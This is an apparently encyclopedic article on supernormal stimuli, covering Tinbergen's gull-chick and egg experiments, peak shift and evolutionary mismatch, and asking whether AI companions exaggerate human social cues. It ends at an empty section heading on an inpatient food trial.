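# Generative AI as a Supernormal Stimulus for Evolved Social and Mating Preferences

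## Supernormal stimuli, evolutionary mismatch and the claim about AI

In the 1930s, the Dutch zoologist Niko Tinbergen found that birds whose own eggs are small, pale blue and flecked with grey preferred to sit on giant, bright blue plaster eggs with black polka dots. He used the term "supernormal stimulus" for an artificial or exaggerated object that draws a stronger response than the natural object the response evolved for.

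In *Supernormal Stimuli* (2010), the psychologist Deirdre Barrett retold the egg experiment and argued that people now make supernormal stimuli for themselves, such as sugary drinks and pornography. Other writers have since extended her argument to generative AI, software that produces text, images and speech on request. Their proposed examples include AI companions, which are chatbots that people use for friendship, emotional support or romance, whether or not they were designed for it. Other examples are generated faces and sexual images, and optimised feeds, which are streams of content that a platform ranks or generates to maximise a measured reaction such as viewing time.

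A cue is a feature that an animal or person responds to because it was once associated with something useful. Blue shell and dark speckles were associated with the bird's own eggs, a sweet taste with calories, and an attentive reply with somebody who cared. The bird responds to the colour and markings and has no separate way of checking for an embryo, so it can respond to an object that has a stronger version of the cue but no embryo. A supernormal stimulus has to draw a stronger response than the real thing, whereas a decoy only has to pass for it. Barrett also mentions the fighting fish that attacks its reflection in a mirror, but it may attack no harder than it would attack a live rival. A chatbot could likewise pass for human company without being more attractive.

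Evolutionary mismatch is a broader idea than supernormal stimuli. It means a poor fit between a trait shaped in past environments and the environment it now operates in. Many authors include harm in the definition. Prosocial World (2024), an organisation for applied evolutionary science, describes the classic case as an adaptation that becomes relatively maladaptive when the environment changes. The philosopher Nathan Cofnas (2016) prefers a neutral definition in *A teleofunctional account of evolutionary mismatch*. On his account, a mismatch exists whenever a change in the environment stops a trait from producing the effect for which natural selection favoured it, or impairs its ability to do so. His example is a mouse that has mechanisms for escaping cats but lives where there are no cats. The mouse is better off there, even though the mechanisms no longer serve their function.

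Liking is the pleasure an experience gives, and wanting is the drive to seek it again. The neuroscientist Kent Berridge and his colleagues assumed until the late 1980s that the two always went together. In *Evolving Concepts of Emotion and Motivation* (2018), Berridge recalls that they changed their minds because of studies of food reward in rats. Much of the evidence concerns dopamine, a chemical messenger that researchers had long taken for the brain's pleasure signal. According to the review *Reconceptualizing anhedonia*, rats with raised dopamine run more eagerly towards sweet food, eat more and work harder for it, but their signs of pleasure do not reliably change. Addiction is the standard human case. Craving for a drug can stay extremely strong long after the drug has stopped giving pleasure, according to *Predicting Behavior With Implicit Measures*.

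Rolls (2025), in *Emotion, Motivation, Reasoning, and How Their Brain Systems Are Related*, disputes the split between wanting and liking. He holds that a single specification of a reward explains both the work an animal does to get it and the emotion it feels on receiving it. If Berridge is right, researchers can infer little from high ratings of a chatbot's replies about how strongly people feel drawn back to it. If Rolls is right, the two measures should mostly agree, and there would be no harm in a study taking both.

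### The claim and its authors

The claim about AI follows a template set by Barrett, who argued that human instincts for food, sex and territorial protection developed for life on the savannah 10,000 years ago, and that evolution has not kept pace with what people have since built. Other animals encounter supernormal stimuli mostly in experiments, but people make their own. Her examples range from French fries and huge-eyed stuffed animals to diatribes about menacing enemies, and she counted supernormal stimuli among the driving forces behind obesity, television addiction and the wars of the twentieth century. Applying the idea this broadly weakens it, because the exaggerated fat and salt in a French fry can be measured against an ancestral diet, but it is hard to say what the natural counterpart of a modern war would be. Barrett's remedy was self-control, since people have brains large enough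 to override an instinct once they recognise what triggered it.

In *Irresistible by Design*, the education researcher Punya Mishra (2025) applied the idea to chatbots, which he called "perhaps the most sophisticated supernormal stimulus yet created". In his account, they exaggerate the appealing side of human company, offering unconditional positive regard, endless patience and perfect attentiveness without the friction of a real relationship. He added that a chatbot can adjust to each user and, over time, pick up the conversational patterns that bring that user back. The plaster egg in the experiment, by contrast, stayed as it was painted. Mishra expected more addiction, dependency and manipulation, and possibly a gradual withdrawal from other people, but he granted that users differ widely and that some do well.

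In March 2025 he wrote that simulated empathy could mislead users. By May, in *Engineered for Attachment* (2025), he wrote more firmly that AI systems intentionally simulate understanding and that this misleads people. His evidence is mainly an ethics article on the companion app Character.AI and press reporting on the same company, including coverage of a teenage user's suicide. As he presents them, both concern how the company designed its product, and neither compares people's responses to a chatbot with their responses to a person. Calling chatbots "supernormal" requires that comparison. His prediction of addiction also goes beyond the evidence. *Psychologists challenge a common assumption about how people get attached to AI* (Dolan, 2026) reports on a 12-study review that did not establish that bonds with chatbots and robots amount to true attachment or a distinct behavioural addiction.

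Mishra also groups attentiveness with lack of friction, which is a different kind of thing. Attentiveness is plausibly a cue, and a chatbot may well supply more of it than a friend can, but lack of friction is the absence of a drawback. In *Fictosexuality, Fictoromance, and Fictophilia*, a qualitative study of people who love fictional characters, participants did describe characters as extraordinarily attractive, but perhaps their most frequent theme was emotional security, because a fictional character cannot disappoint anyone. Someone might prefer a chatbot for that reason alone, without responding to any exaggerated cue.

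*Artificial Intelligence, Fundamental Motives, and Evolutionary Mismatch* (Lim, Yong and Tan, 2025) is the most systematic treatment. It examines five of the motives that evolution plausibly shaped: self-protection, finding a mate, keeping a mate, social status and affiliation (forming and keeping friendships and alliances). Cues in the environment activate a motive, which then influences what people notice and do. A feature of AI matches a motive when it helps people reach the motive's goal, and mismatches it when it engages the motive in a way that leads them away from that goal. Lim and colleagues distinguish mismatches that a new environment forces on its inhabitants, such as artificial light that confuses insects steering by the moon, from "hijacked" mismatches, in which a novel stimulus wins out over the one the mechanism evolved to process. Their example of a hijacked mismatch is sugar,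 and this kind is very close to Tinbergen's idea of a supernormal stimulus.

Lim and colleagues give examples of both match and mismatch in mating. As examples of match, a chatbot can help a person write a dating profile, and one man reportedly used ChatGPT to talk to more than 5,000 women on Tinder and became engaged to one of them. They also cite an experiment in which people in relationships desired their partners more after flirting with a virtual character. Mismatch can arise when generated images of attractive people, together with dating apps, make it seem that hundreds or thousands of possible mates are available, whereas an ancestral human would have met a few dozen in a lifetime. People may then become slower to commit, even though the real supply has not changed.

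The same feature may be a match for one person and a mismatch for another. Lim and colleagues point out that the profile that helps its owner also makes it harder for its readers to judge him. Their article is a theoretical review without new data, and they note that few studies have examined how AI on dating apps affects users.

One of the three, Jose Yong, takes a darker view in an article with Satoshi Kanazawa. Yong and Kanazawa (2025), in *Why Evolutionary Mismatches Are Ubiquitous While Evolutionary Matches Are Rare*, define a match as a change, such as a new technology, that solves an adaptive problem people could not otherwise solve and creates no new problem. They think technologies usually start as matches and seldom stay so, for three reasons:

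- Oversupply: societies build a remedy for the people who need it most and then give it to everybody. Supermarkets feed those who could not feed themselves, and overfeed many of the rest.
- Hyperstimulation: an exaggerated stimulus triggers the evolved response too often or too strongly. People judge each reward against a reference level from past experience, and that level soon climbs to the best they have had, so the natural version comes to seem dull.
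- Hypostimulation: an ability weakens because a tool has taken over its work, as fitness does when people drive short distances.

People then turn to another technology to solve each new problem. Yong and Kanazawa mention Neuro-sama, an online personality run entirely by AI, to which some viewers feel emotionally connected. They write, without giving measurements, that such ties may temporarily relieve loneliness but leave its causes in place.

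The rarity that Yong and Kanazawa describe follows partly from their definition. Almost every important technology creates some new problem, and they say explicitly that the severity of the problem does not matter. They even class modern medicine as a mismatch, because it keeps alive people whom natural selection would have removed. So even if AI companions are a mismatch in this sense, we learn very little from that about whether a lonely person is better off with one.

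### A four-part test

Much of the writing about AI moves from "people like it" to "people prefer it to the real thing" to "it harms them" as though these were one claim. The following test keeps them apart. It is this reference's own, and each later case has to meet it part by part:

1. The object carries an identifiable cue that people evolved to respond to.
2. It draws a response above the level that the natural object draws.
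3. People choose it over the natural object when they could have either.
4. It fails to deliver what the response evolved to secure.

A stimulus is supernormal if it presents an evolved cue and produces a response above the natural level, whether or not it causes harm. For example, Yong and Kanazawa regard "spin" classes, which combine stationary cycling with loud music and an energetic instructor, as hyperstimulating, but the people who attend get real exercise.

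A stimulus competes with the natural object when people choose it over that object. A person can respond strongly to a film and still go out to meet friends, in which case the film has not replaced time with them. Both options must also be available. Somebody who talks to a chatbot at three in the morning because nobody else is awake has not preferred it to a friend, and figures for total use don't distinguish that person from one who let a friend's call go unanswered to keep chatting.

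A substitute is harmful only if an animal chooses it over the real thing and it fails to provide the same benefit. A bird that sits on a plaster egg instead of its own hatches no chick. Cofnas's mouse is a reason for some caution even here, because an animal can thrive while its evolved response misses its target. Testing whether AI company is harmful therefore requires stating what human company provides, such as practical help, a partner or relief from loneliness, and then finding evidence on whether people who choose the chatbot go without it and are worse off.

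### Whether the claim can fail

A sceptic may object that "supernormal" only relabels whatever people like, since a theorist can always find an instinct that a popular thing exploits, and no observation could count against the explanation. The term is easy to apply too broadly. *The ARCH model*, a 2025 framework for explaining behaviour, has a section headed "Culture as supernormal stimulus", and a term that covers culture in general excludes very little.

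In the late 1970s, the biologists Stephen Jay Gould and Richard Lewontin accused their colleagues of accepting any plausible story about what a trait was for. Gould called these explanations "just-so stories", after Kipling's book. In *Evolutionary Psychology Hypotheses Are Testable and Falsifiable*, Costello, Sedlacek and colleagues (2026) reply that the problem is vague hypotheses. They argue that a hypothesis is falsifiable if it entails concrete predictions that obtainable evidence could contradict, and if it must be rejected when those predictions fail. They list evolutionary hypotheses that met this standard and were refuted, including the proposal that women's preferences in men shift around ovulation.

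Claims about supernormal stimuli can fail a test in the same way. Cuckoo chicks beg with calls that drive some foster parents to feed them as they would a whole brood. Tian, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Supernormal Stimulus Begging Calls of Brood‐Parasitic Nestlings Depress the Parental Care*, predicted that barn swallows, which cuckoos rarely use as hosts, would also bring more food when they heard cuckoo calls. Over three breeding seasons in north-eastern China, they put a speaker beside swallow nests and played cuckoo calls, swallow calls or nothing for an hour at a time. Males fed their young less often during the cuckoo calls than during silence or the calls of swallow chicks. Females also fed less when the calls came from cuckoos that reed warblers had raised. The cuckoo recordings were a few decibels quieter than the swallow ones, which weakens the comparison somewhat, but the predicted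 increase did not appear. Because Tian and colleagues had specified the cue, the natural comparison and the expected direction beforehand, the result could count against their claim about barn swallows. The general idea of a supernormal stimulus is too broad for one such result to refute.

Writers on AI have mostly not taken this step. Yong and Kanazawa answer the charge that any bad outcome can be called a mismatch by requiring that something new in the environment cause it. That rules out long-standing problems but few modern ones, since nearly everything about modern life is new. Lim and colleagues face a more serious difficulty. They predict that humanlike AI will arouse distrust, because people may treat it as an outsider, and they also expect it to engage romantic motives. Both predictions may hold for different people or settings, but unless researchers specify in advance which cues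 activate which motives, the framework is consistent with both attraction and aversion.

Konrad Lorenz, another founder of ethology, proposed a related idea, the "baby schema", which is the set of infant features, such as large eyes and a large head, that supposedly prompts care. Kawaguchi and Waller (2024), in *Lorenz's classic 'baby schema'*, found that some researchers use the term for the difference between infants and adults, while others use it for the degree to which a feature makes a face cute. They also found that researchers had assumed the effect carries across species, though few studies had demonstrated this. Comparing a chatbot with a person is like comparing an infant with an adult, in that the two differ in many ways and a preference for one does not identify the cue behind it. A stronger design varies one cue by degrees, as some trials of AI companions do with warmth, and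 includes a human reply to the same message. If attentiveness is the cue, people should respond more strongly as it rises beyond what a friend would offer. If the response levels off at the human level, or falls as it did among the swallows, attentiveness is not a supernormal stimulus for those people, even if they enjoy the conversation.

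## Animal experiments and why exaggerated cues work

Herring gull chicks beg for food by pecking at the parent's bill, which is yellow with a red patch near the tip of its lower half. The parent responds by regurgitating food. In a study published with A. C. Perdeck in 1950, Tinbergen tested which features of the parent trigger the pecking. His team held models of a gull's head in front of newly hatched chicks and counted the pecks. Because the chicks would peck at a crude imitation, the experimenters could change one feature at a time and compare the counts.

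The chicks pecked about equally at a natural head, a wooden model of one and a bill with no head. They pecked more at some models with a long, narrow bill than at the normal models. They responded most strongly to a long, thin red rod with three white rings near its pointed tip, which looks very little like a gull.

### Repeating the red rod experiment

Tinbergen and Perdeck did not test whether the rod's lead was statistically significant. *Pecking Response in Lesser Black-backed Gull Chicks Larus fuscus* (Ross-Smith, 2009) tested this in a closely related species, using 31 chicks that had hatched in an incubator and never seen a parent. In 30 seconds, they pecked an average of 21.7 times at the rod and 17.1 times at a flat card model of an adult's head, a statistically significant difference. With another 22 chicks, the gap was wider, at 20.9 pecks against 10.4.

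Ross-Smith also gave the model head the rod's features one at a time. Adding three white stripes across the bill raised the number of pecks from 10.4 to 17.1. A red bill raised it to 13.9, though this increase could have been due to chance, and making the bill longer or thinner barely changed it. The four increases add up to 10.95 pecks, very close to the 10.5 more pecks that the whole rod received than the head.

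Tinbergen (1948), in *Social Releasers and the Experimental Method Required for Their Study*, called this adding up "heterogeneous summation". Several separate cues feed one response, and a strong cue can make up for a weak or missing one. His example was the grayling butterfly, whose males chase passing females. A pale model that glides attracts few males, but painting it dark or making it flutter increases its attractiveness equally well. Summation explains how the rod can work without a head, an eye or a yellow bill, since its stripes and red color more than make up for their absence.

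It is less certain how strongly chicks prefer the rod to the ordinary head. In a third experiment, Ross-Smith showed chicks the rod, the ordinary head and four heads that each had three of the rod's four features. The rod drew 22.0 pecks and the ordinary head 20.1, not a reliable difference. The rod's count had hardly changed from the previous experiment, but the ordinary head's had about doubled. She suspected that so many attractive models had raised the chicks' general readiness to peck. Tinbergen had warned that if one test begins before the effect of the last has worn off, a weak model may draw a stronger response because of the excitement that a strong one caused. The two experiments used different chicks on different days, so the comparison is loose, but it suggests that an animal's response to the natural object depends partly on what it has just seen.

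Researchers also disagree about what the rod exaggerates. Tinbergen and Perdeck thought that a chick crouching under its parent sees the bill from below, where it looks narrow and the red patch looks like a long streak. Ross-Smith made a model of this view, and the chicks pecked at it no more than at the ordinary profile. The explanation also doesn't account for the white stripes, which were the rod's most effective feature and which no large white-headed gull has on its bill. She thought the rod more likely resembles food, since parents on Flat Holm often bring young chicks ragworms, which are reddish and segmented. She also cited an experiment by Conover and Miller (1981) in which chicks called to models of a head but stayed fairly quiet in front of rods, even while pecking them hard.

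If chicks mistake the rod for a worm, then Tinbergen compared it with the wrong natural object. A fair test of supernormality would compare the rod with a real worm, which the chicks might peck at just as hard. Ross-Smith could not rule out another possibility, that the response is an accident of how the chick's nervous system is built.

Results in other species were mixed. In *Pecking of Laughing Gull Chicks at Models of the Parental Head* (1962), Hailman reported that nine laughing gull chicks pecked 26.8 times a minute at a model with a normal bill and 20.7 times at one with a very long, thin bill. The difference could have been due to chance, but the chicks showed no sign of preferring the exaggerated bill. Later work that Ross-Smith cites did find supernormal pecking in laughing gulls. In *The Pecking Response of Young Arctic Terns Sterna macrura* (1964), Quine and Cullen reported that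 tern chicks pecked less at a plain red beak, the adult's natural colour in the breeding season, than at a red beak with a black tip. Adding a contrasting spot also increased pecking. Strong contrast may therefore be the cue that the white stripes exaggerate, in terns as well as gulls.

### The missing colour experiment

Textbooks often pair the rod with another of Tinbergen's findings, that chicks prefer a red patch on the bill to one of any other colour. This finding has a more complicated history, beginning in 1937, when the German ornithologist Friedrich Goethe showed chicks two stuffed gull heads, one with its natural red patch and one with the patch painted yellow. Two chicks taken from a nest pecked 66 times at the red-patched head and 26 times at the other. Tinbergen accepted the result and suggested trying other colours and moving the patch to the base of the bill.

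He ran such an experiment himself in 1947 and published the results the next year. Unexpectedly, the chicks pecked more at a black patch than at a red one. In 1949 he blamed his method. He had presented the red-patched model much more often than the others, and he concluded that the chicks had grown used to it and stopped responding.

The Dutch biologist Carel ten Cate traced what happened next in a 2009 essay, *Niko Tinbergen and the red patch on the herring gull's beak*. According to Blipfoto's *Life in Newburgh on Ythan*, a photographer's journal, Tinbergen ran a further test in which he presented red and black equally often, and red scored higher. He used the result to calculate a correction factor and applied it to the original counts, which lowered the other colours' scores relative to red. He disclosed the correction at first but left it out of his books *The Study of Instinct* (1951)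 and *The Herring Gull's World* (1953), and readers took the adjusted figures for the results of a simple experiment. As Acronym Required's *Gulled?* sums up the essay, Tinbergen never ran the definitive experiment, and textbooks then shortened his already shortened account.

*Nature* covered the story under the headline "Classical behavioural studies flawed". Its report, which *Taking science on faith* (2009) quotes, compared the study to an anecdote that grew "slightly more legendary each time its author retold the story". The essay itself was more measured. Its abstract, which Machteld (2013) reproduces, relates the changes to their historical context and to "expectancy biases", researchers' tendency to find what they expect.

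*Tinbergen revisited* (ten Cate, Bruins and colleagues, 2009) reports the missing experiment, which used replicas of the original models. The researchers first repeated Tinbergen's procedure, presenting the red-patched model more often than the rest, and red again failed to come first. When they presented all the models equally often, the red-patched one moved to the top and the others kept the same ranking. The chicks had lost interest in the red-patched model disproportionately when they saw it too often, as Tinbergen had guessed, and his corrected figures were reasonably close to the new results.

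So the preference for red and his explanation of the odd result still hold, but the original data do not demonstrate the preference. A different kind of test also suggests that chicks prefer red. Around 1970, in *Brightness Dependence of Colour Preferences in Herring Gull Chicks*, Delius and Thompson let chicks walk towards one of two lit panels. In their first experiment, the chicks chose red over green in 69 to 81 per cent of trials, whatever the brightness of the red light.

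The colour experiments provide little evidence about supernormal stimuli, since red is the natural colour of the patch and a chick that prefers it is responding normally. They do show how easily an experimenter can mistake another stimulus for a supernormal one. In the 1948 counts, the black patch drew more pecks than the red one because the chicks were tired of red. The counts alone would have suggested that black was a supernormal stimulus. Any comparison between a familiar natural object and a novel artificial one carries the same risk, unless the experimenter presents both equally often.

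### Eggs and beer bottles

Tinbergen and Perdeck's method measures how strongly a chick responds to each model in turn. It does not show which model the chick would choose if offered both, which is the third part of the test. Tinbergen knew that response strength and choice can differ. When he put female grayling butterflies with a mixture of normal males and males whose scent organs he had removed, the females accepted both equally often. When he tested the two groups separately, the normal males did markedly better. Apparently the scent excited a female without directing her to the male that produced it, so a scentless male nearby could benefit.

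Egg experiments come closer to testing choice, because a bird can sit on only some of the objects in front of it. Tinbergen reported that an oystercatcher would try to brood a dummy egg far larger than its own, even with its own egg beside it. The bird responded to size, chose the larger object and would have hatched nothing from it. This experiment meets all four parts of the test more clearly than the red rod does.

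Gulls respond to size in the same way. In the 1950s and 1960s, Tinbergen's former pupil Gerard Baerends took about two hundred fake eggs to a gull colony on the Dutch island of Terschelling. Some had unusual patterns, and others were square, flat or gigantic. He and his students replaced real eggs with the fakes or placed the fakes beside nests. According to the University of Groningen's *Baerends' eggs*, the gulls paid little attention to spots or colour. They ignored flat eggs and disliked square ones, but did everything they could to retrieve a very large object with rounded corners.

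Exaggerating a feature of an egg therefore works only if the species responds to that feature. The songbirds that preferred bright blue eggs with black polka dots were responding to colour and pattern, to which gulls are largely indifferent. In an earlier experiment that Tinbergen describes, gulls sat equally readily on blue, yellow, black and white eggs. Red eggs were an exception. A gull given a red egg of normal shape would begin to sit, peck at the egg, and begin to sit again, because the shape prompted it to incubate and the colour prompted it to peck. One object can carry cues for two incompatible responses, and exaggerating both would not necessarily make it more attractive.

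The best-known insect example is the Australian jewel beetle *Julodimorpha bakewelli*. In 1983 the entomologists Darryl Gwynne and David Rentz described males trying to mate with discarded "stubbies", which are short brown beer bottles. The glass is similar in colour and shine to the female's wing covers, and its rows of small raised beads resemble the pits in them. The males gained no offspring from this, so the bottles triggered the mating response without providing the benefit it evolved to secure.

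It is less certain whether the males prefer bottles to females. Gwynne and Rentz published a brief field observation, and a male on a bottle may not have had a female in view. Tinbergen pointed out that very strong motivation lowers an animal's threshold until it responds to almost anything, and he mentioned a captive robin that mated with a dead companion. A mating attempt alone therefore does not show that an object is a supernormal stimulus.

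There is evidence of a real preference in the silver-washed fritillary, a butterfly. Males responded more strongly when an experimenter sped up the flashing pattern that a female's wings make in flight. They also chose plain orange paper models over receptive females with ordinary markings.

### Cuckoo chicks

Biologists often cite the cuckoo chick as a supernormal stimulus that evolved without human help. A common cuckoo hatches in the nest of a smaller bird, such as a reed warbler, and pushes out the other eggs and chicks. The foster parents then feed it until it is much larger than they are. Its bright, wide gape and rapid calls seem to exaggerate the signals of a hungry warbler chick.

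Whether a cue is exaggerated depends on the natural object it is compared with, which can be hard to choose. A cuckoo chick's calls imitate a whole brood because, as Tian and colleagues explain, it needs as much food as all the host's young together. It draws far more care than a single warbler chick would, but perhaps only about as much as the parents would give a full nest of their own. Compared with a full nest, the cuckoo is a good imitation of several chicks.

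Tomáš Grim and Marcel Honza raised this doubt in a 2001 study of reed warblers, *Does supernormal stimulus influence parental behaviour of the cuckoo's host?* Noble and colleagues had already concluded in 1999 that the cuckoo's red gape is not a supernormal stimulus for three of its common hosts. The cuckoo certainly meets the fourth part of the test, since the warblers raise none of their own young. It does not clearly meet the second, since a parent can lose its whole brood by responding to a signal of normal strength.

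### Open-ended preferences

One explanation for why an animal might respond more strongly to something its ancestors never met is that natural selection can act only on responses to objects that occur. Suppose the eggs in a population range in size from 8 to 10 units, and birds do best by favouring the larger ones. One bird's urge to sit keeps rising for eggs of 11, 12 and 20 units, while another's peaks at 10 and then falls. Because no egg is larger than 10, the two birds behave identically and leave the same number of young. Selection therefore doesn't remove the open-ended preference, which affects behaviour only when somebody puts a plaster egg of 20 units in the nest.

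A preference for larger eggs can still be useful within the natural range. Ross-Smith cites evidence that gull chicks from larger eggs hatch in better condition, so a parent with room for a limited number of eggs may benefit from favouring the larger ones.

By this argument, an open-ended preference can persist but need not, because selection does not favour it over an urge that peaks at 10. Something else has to make "the more the better" the likelier rule. It may simply be the simpler one, since a rule with an upper limit needs extra machinery that brings the bird no benefit. Another possibility comes from work described by Ross-Smith, in which the biologists Anthony Arak and Magnus Enquist used simple neural networks in 1993 to study how animals recognise signals. The networks developed strong responses to some stimuli that had played no part in their evolution, and these hidden preferences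 could push real signals towards exaggeration.

Hidden preferences also appear in living animals. Female least auklets, small seabirds whose males have no crest, prefer males fitted with the crest of a related species. Females of a South American frog species prefer calls that end in an extra note that their own males never produce. Similarly, Hailman's laughing gull chicks pecked at the red spot on a model herring gull's bill as well as at the bill's tip, although their own parents have no such spot.

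A preference may also have evolved for a different purpose. Many animals need carotenoids, the pigments that make some foods red or orange, but cannot produce them. An attraction to red helps these animals find food, and it can then influence their choice of mate. Ross-Smith cites several fish species in which females are drawn to red males whether or not males of their species are red in nature. The first part of the four-part test needs care in such cases, because the female's response to red did evolve, but for finding food. A red male is therefore exploiting a foraging cue rather than exaggerating a mating cue.

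The preference may level off even where it has a clear direction. Velando, Kim and Noguera (2013), in *Begging response of gull chicks to the red spot*, varied the size of the spot on a dummy head within its natural range and found that spot size strongly influenced how intensely chicks begged. Ross-Smith found that once the spot passed a certain size, chicks responded well to it and further increases made little difference. Delius and Thompson likewise found that a tenfold change in the brightness of red light barely changed its appeal, while green light lost most of its appeal at intermediate brightness and recovered it at lower and higher brightness.

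### Peak shift

Learning can produce a similar effect. Suppose an experimenter rewards an animal for responding to one stimulus but not to a similar one. When the animal is later shown a range of stimuli, it often responds most to one it has never seen, which differs from the unrewarded stimulus in the same way as the rewarded one does, but by more. Psychologists call this peak shift. In the classic experiment, published by H. M. Hanson in 1959, pigeons earned food by pecking at a yellowish-green light of 550 nanometres and earned nothing at a slightly longer wavelength. Afterwards they pecked most at a slightly greener light of about 540 nanometres.

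The American psychologist Kenneth Spence had proposed an explanation in 1937. Reward builds a tendency to respond, called excitation, which is strongest at the rewarded stimulus and weakens as stimuli become less similar to it. Lack of reward builds a tendency to hold back, called inhibition, which spreads in the same way around the unrewarded stimulus. The strength of the animal's response to any stimulus is the excitation minus the inhibition.

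A worked example makes the shift visible. Put the rewarded stimulus at 0 on some scale, such as wavelength, and the unrewarded one at −1. Let both tendencies follow a bell curve of the same width, with inhibition half as strong as excitation. The response at any point x is then

f(x) = exp(−x²/2) − 0.5·exp(−(x+1)²/2)

The values at a few points are:

| x | Excitation | Inhibition | Response f(x) |
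|---|---|---|---|
| −1 (unrewarded) | 0.61 | 0.50 | 0.11 |
| 0 (rewarded) | 1.00 | 0.30 | 0.70 |
| 0.29 | 0.96 | 0.22 | 0.74 |
| 0.6 | 0.84 | 0.14 | 0.70 |
| 1 | 0.61 | 0.07 | 0.54 |
| 2 | 0.14 | 0.01 | 0.13 |

The response is 0.70 at the rewarded stimulus (x = 0) but peaks at 0.74 near x = 0.29. Excitation is highest at x = 0, where its curve is flat, so a small step to the right barely reduces it. The same step noticeably reduces inhibition, because x = 0 is on the slope of the inhibition curve. The response therefore rises with distance from the unrewarded stimulus until excitation falls as fast as inhibition.

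The supernormal effect in this example is small and confined to a narrow range. The best stimulus beats the rewarded one by only about 6 per cent. By x = 0.6 the response has fallen back to its level for the rewarded stimulus, and at x = 2 it is 0.13, far below that level. Different assumptions would change these numbers. If the unrewarded stimulus were at −3 instead of −1, inhibition would hardly reach the rewarded stimulus and the peak would shift by less than 0.02. But as long as excitation and inhibition both fade with distance, an extreme enough stimulus will draw almost no response.

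Peak shift therefore predicts that exaggeration strengthens the response up to a point and then weakens it. An open-ended preference predicts that the response keeps rising, at least until the animal can no longer sense the increase. A researcher has to test a wide enough range of stimuli to tell them apart. Someone who tested the example only at 0, 0.1 and 0.2 would find responses of 0.70, 0.72 and 0.74 and might conclude that more is always better. The same applies to studies of human body shape that invoke peak shift, and to experiments on chatbot warmth, where testing two levels cannot distinguish a steady rise from a rise followed by a fall.

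Ross-Smith offered 54 chicks striped rods of seven thicknesses, from 1 to 12 millimetres. The thinnest drew 13.3 pecks in 30 seconds. The count rose to 18.6 for rods of 3 and 4.5 millimetres, then fell to 16.1 at 10 millimetres and 15.7 at 12. The chicks responded to stripes in a similar way. They far preferred a striped bar to a plain red one, but they liked stripes of 2 or 3 millimetres best, and covering the whole bar with stripes was generally no better than putting three stripes at the end.

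Even this classic supernormal stimulus has an optimum. Over the range tested, the chicks did not have an open-ended preference for thin objects or for more stripes. This optimum does not prove that peak shift was the cause, because an inborn preference can also have a peak. A chick may be unable to see or aim at a very thin rod, or it may be looking for something the thickness of a worm. The optimum therefore doesn't show whether the preference was learned or inherited. The chicks in the thickness experiment came from nests and may already have learned something about bills, but incubator-hatched chicks with no such training also preferred the rod to the head.

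Some biologists think the distinction between supernormal responses and peak shift is artificial. Ross-Smith reports that Stefano Ghirlanda and Magnus Enquist treat them as essentially the same phenomenon, because in both an animal extends a response from familiar stimuli to new ones. Carel ten Cate and Candy Rowe place them on a continuum according to how much experience contributes. Still, one useful difference is that peak shift can only exaggerate a feature the animal has already encountered, because the animal needs a rewarded example to start from, whereas an inborn bias can favour a wholly new feature, as the auklets' liking for crests shows.

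Both accounts could apply to choosing a mate. Young birds of many species learn what a partner should look like from their parents. If a young male has to tell his mother from his father by beak colour, peak shift would lead him to prefer females whose beak colour differs from his father's slightly more than his mother's does. Ross-Smith cites work in which ten Cate and colleagues used this mechanism to explain how learned preferences can drive the evolution of exaggerated ornaments.

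### When animals evolve or learn resistance

In *Parasites and supernormal manipulation* (2001), Øistein Holen and colleagues examined why animals have not evolved to ignore exaggerated signals. They used game theory to study when a parasite can keep exploiting its host with such a signal. In their model, the parasite chooses how strongly to signal, and the host either accepts everyone who gives the signal or rejects those whose signal is suspiciously strong. A stronger signal may extract more care, but it also makes the parasite easier to detect.

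In a model of signalling between parasites and hosts, the only stable outcome is for hosts to accept all signallers and for parasites to signal at the intensity that benefits them most. This outcome is stable only if that intensity stays below a threshold that depends on how common parasites are. Above the threshold, hosts that reject strong signals do better than hosts that accept them, so rejection spreads through the population. Supernormal manipulation can therefore last only where parasites are rare enough.

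A much simpler calculation than theirs illustrates the idea. Suppose a fraction p of the young in a host's care are parasites. The host loses c by accepting a parasite, and being choosy loses it k for every chick it judges, including both the time spent and the occasional rejection of its own young. Being choosy leaves the host better off when p × c is greater than k. If k is 1 and c is 20, that happens once parasites make up more than 5 per cent of the young. If a more exaggerated signal extracts twice as much care, c becomes 40 and the threshold drops to 2.5 per cent. An exaggerated signal is also easier to tell from an honest one, which reduces k and lowers the threshold further.

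In the wild, host defences are easiest to see in eggs. Some birds have evolved egg "signatures", patterns that differ between females but vary little within a clutch, so that a foreign egg stands out. *Hosts elevate either within-clutch consistency or between-clutch distinctiveness of egg phenotypes* finds that hosts strengthen either the consistency within a clutch or the differences between clutches, rather than both together. Against such a host, a parasite does better with a close copy than with an exaggerated egg. According to Xu, Servedio and colleagues (2023), in *Host learning selects for the coevolution of greater egg mimicry*, when hosts learn what their eggs look like, evolution favours parasites whose eggs match more closely and hosts that reject smaller differences.

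These defences depend on conditions that many supernormal stimuli do not meet. The exaggerated object has to be common and harmful enough for the benefits of resistance to outweigh its drawbacks. It also has to persist for many generations, which beer bottles have not done for jewel beetles. Finally, animals that resist must leave more offspring than those that do not, so an object that wastes a little time without reducing the number of offspring produces no evolved resistance.

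An animal can learn within its lifetime to ignore crude imitations, but it needs experience of the real thing. Tinbergen describes work from 1940 by Alfred Seitz on a cichlid fish. Males that grew up among their own species courted only live females, and Seitz could not make a dummy good enough to fool them. A male that he had reared in isolation courted a plain silvery ball. Upbringing made no such difference to fighting, as both the isolated male and the normally reared males attacked crude dummies that had the right shape, shine and spots. Seitz's evidence on isolation comes from a single fish, but it suggests that experience can protect one social response against crude imitations while leaving another just as easy to trigger.

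## Processed food as a human precedent

Early humans often had too little to eat, so natural selection favoured people who sought out sugar and fat, which supply energy, and salt, which the body needs and cannot make. Natural foods seldom combine these in large amounts. Fruit is sweet but usually has very little fat, and nuts are fatty but hardly sweet. Milk is an exception because it contains both sugar and fat. Manufacturers can combine all three in any amount, and Barrett and others have called the resulting foods supernormal stimuli.

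Most of the research concerns ultra-processed food, the top category in a classification system called Nova, which sorts foods by how and why manufacturers process them. The category covers factory-made products built from ingredients such as isolated starches, oils and proteins, often with flavourings and other additives. It includes breakfast cereals and mass-produced bread as well as sweets, and Americans get about 55 per cent of their calories from it. Because Nova classifies foods by processing, a trial of ultra-processed food does not necessarily test the effect of exaggerated cues.

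A 2018 brain-imaging study led by Alexandra DiFeliceantonio tested the pairing of fat and carbohydrate more directly. *Even when calories and nutrients match, ultraprocessed foods trigger a larger insulin surge* (Dolan, 2026) reports that people would pay more per calorie for snacks that combined the two than for equally liked snacks rich in only one. The combined snacks also produced more activity in the striatum, a deep brain region that helps govern reward and habit. This is what one would expect if the pairing increased wanting without increasing liking.

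### The inpatient trial

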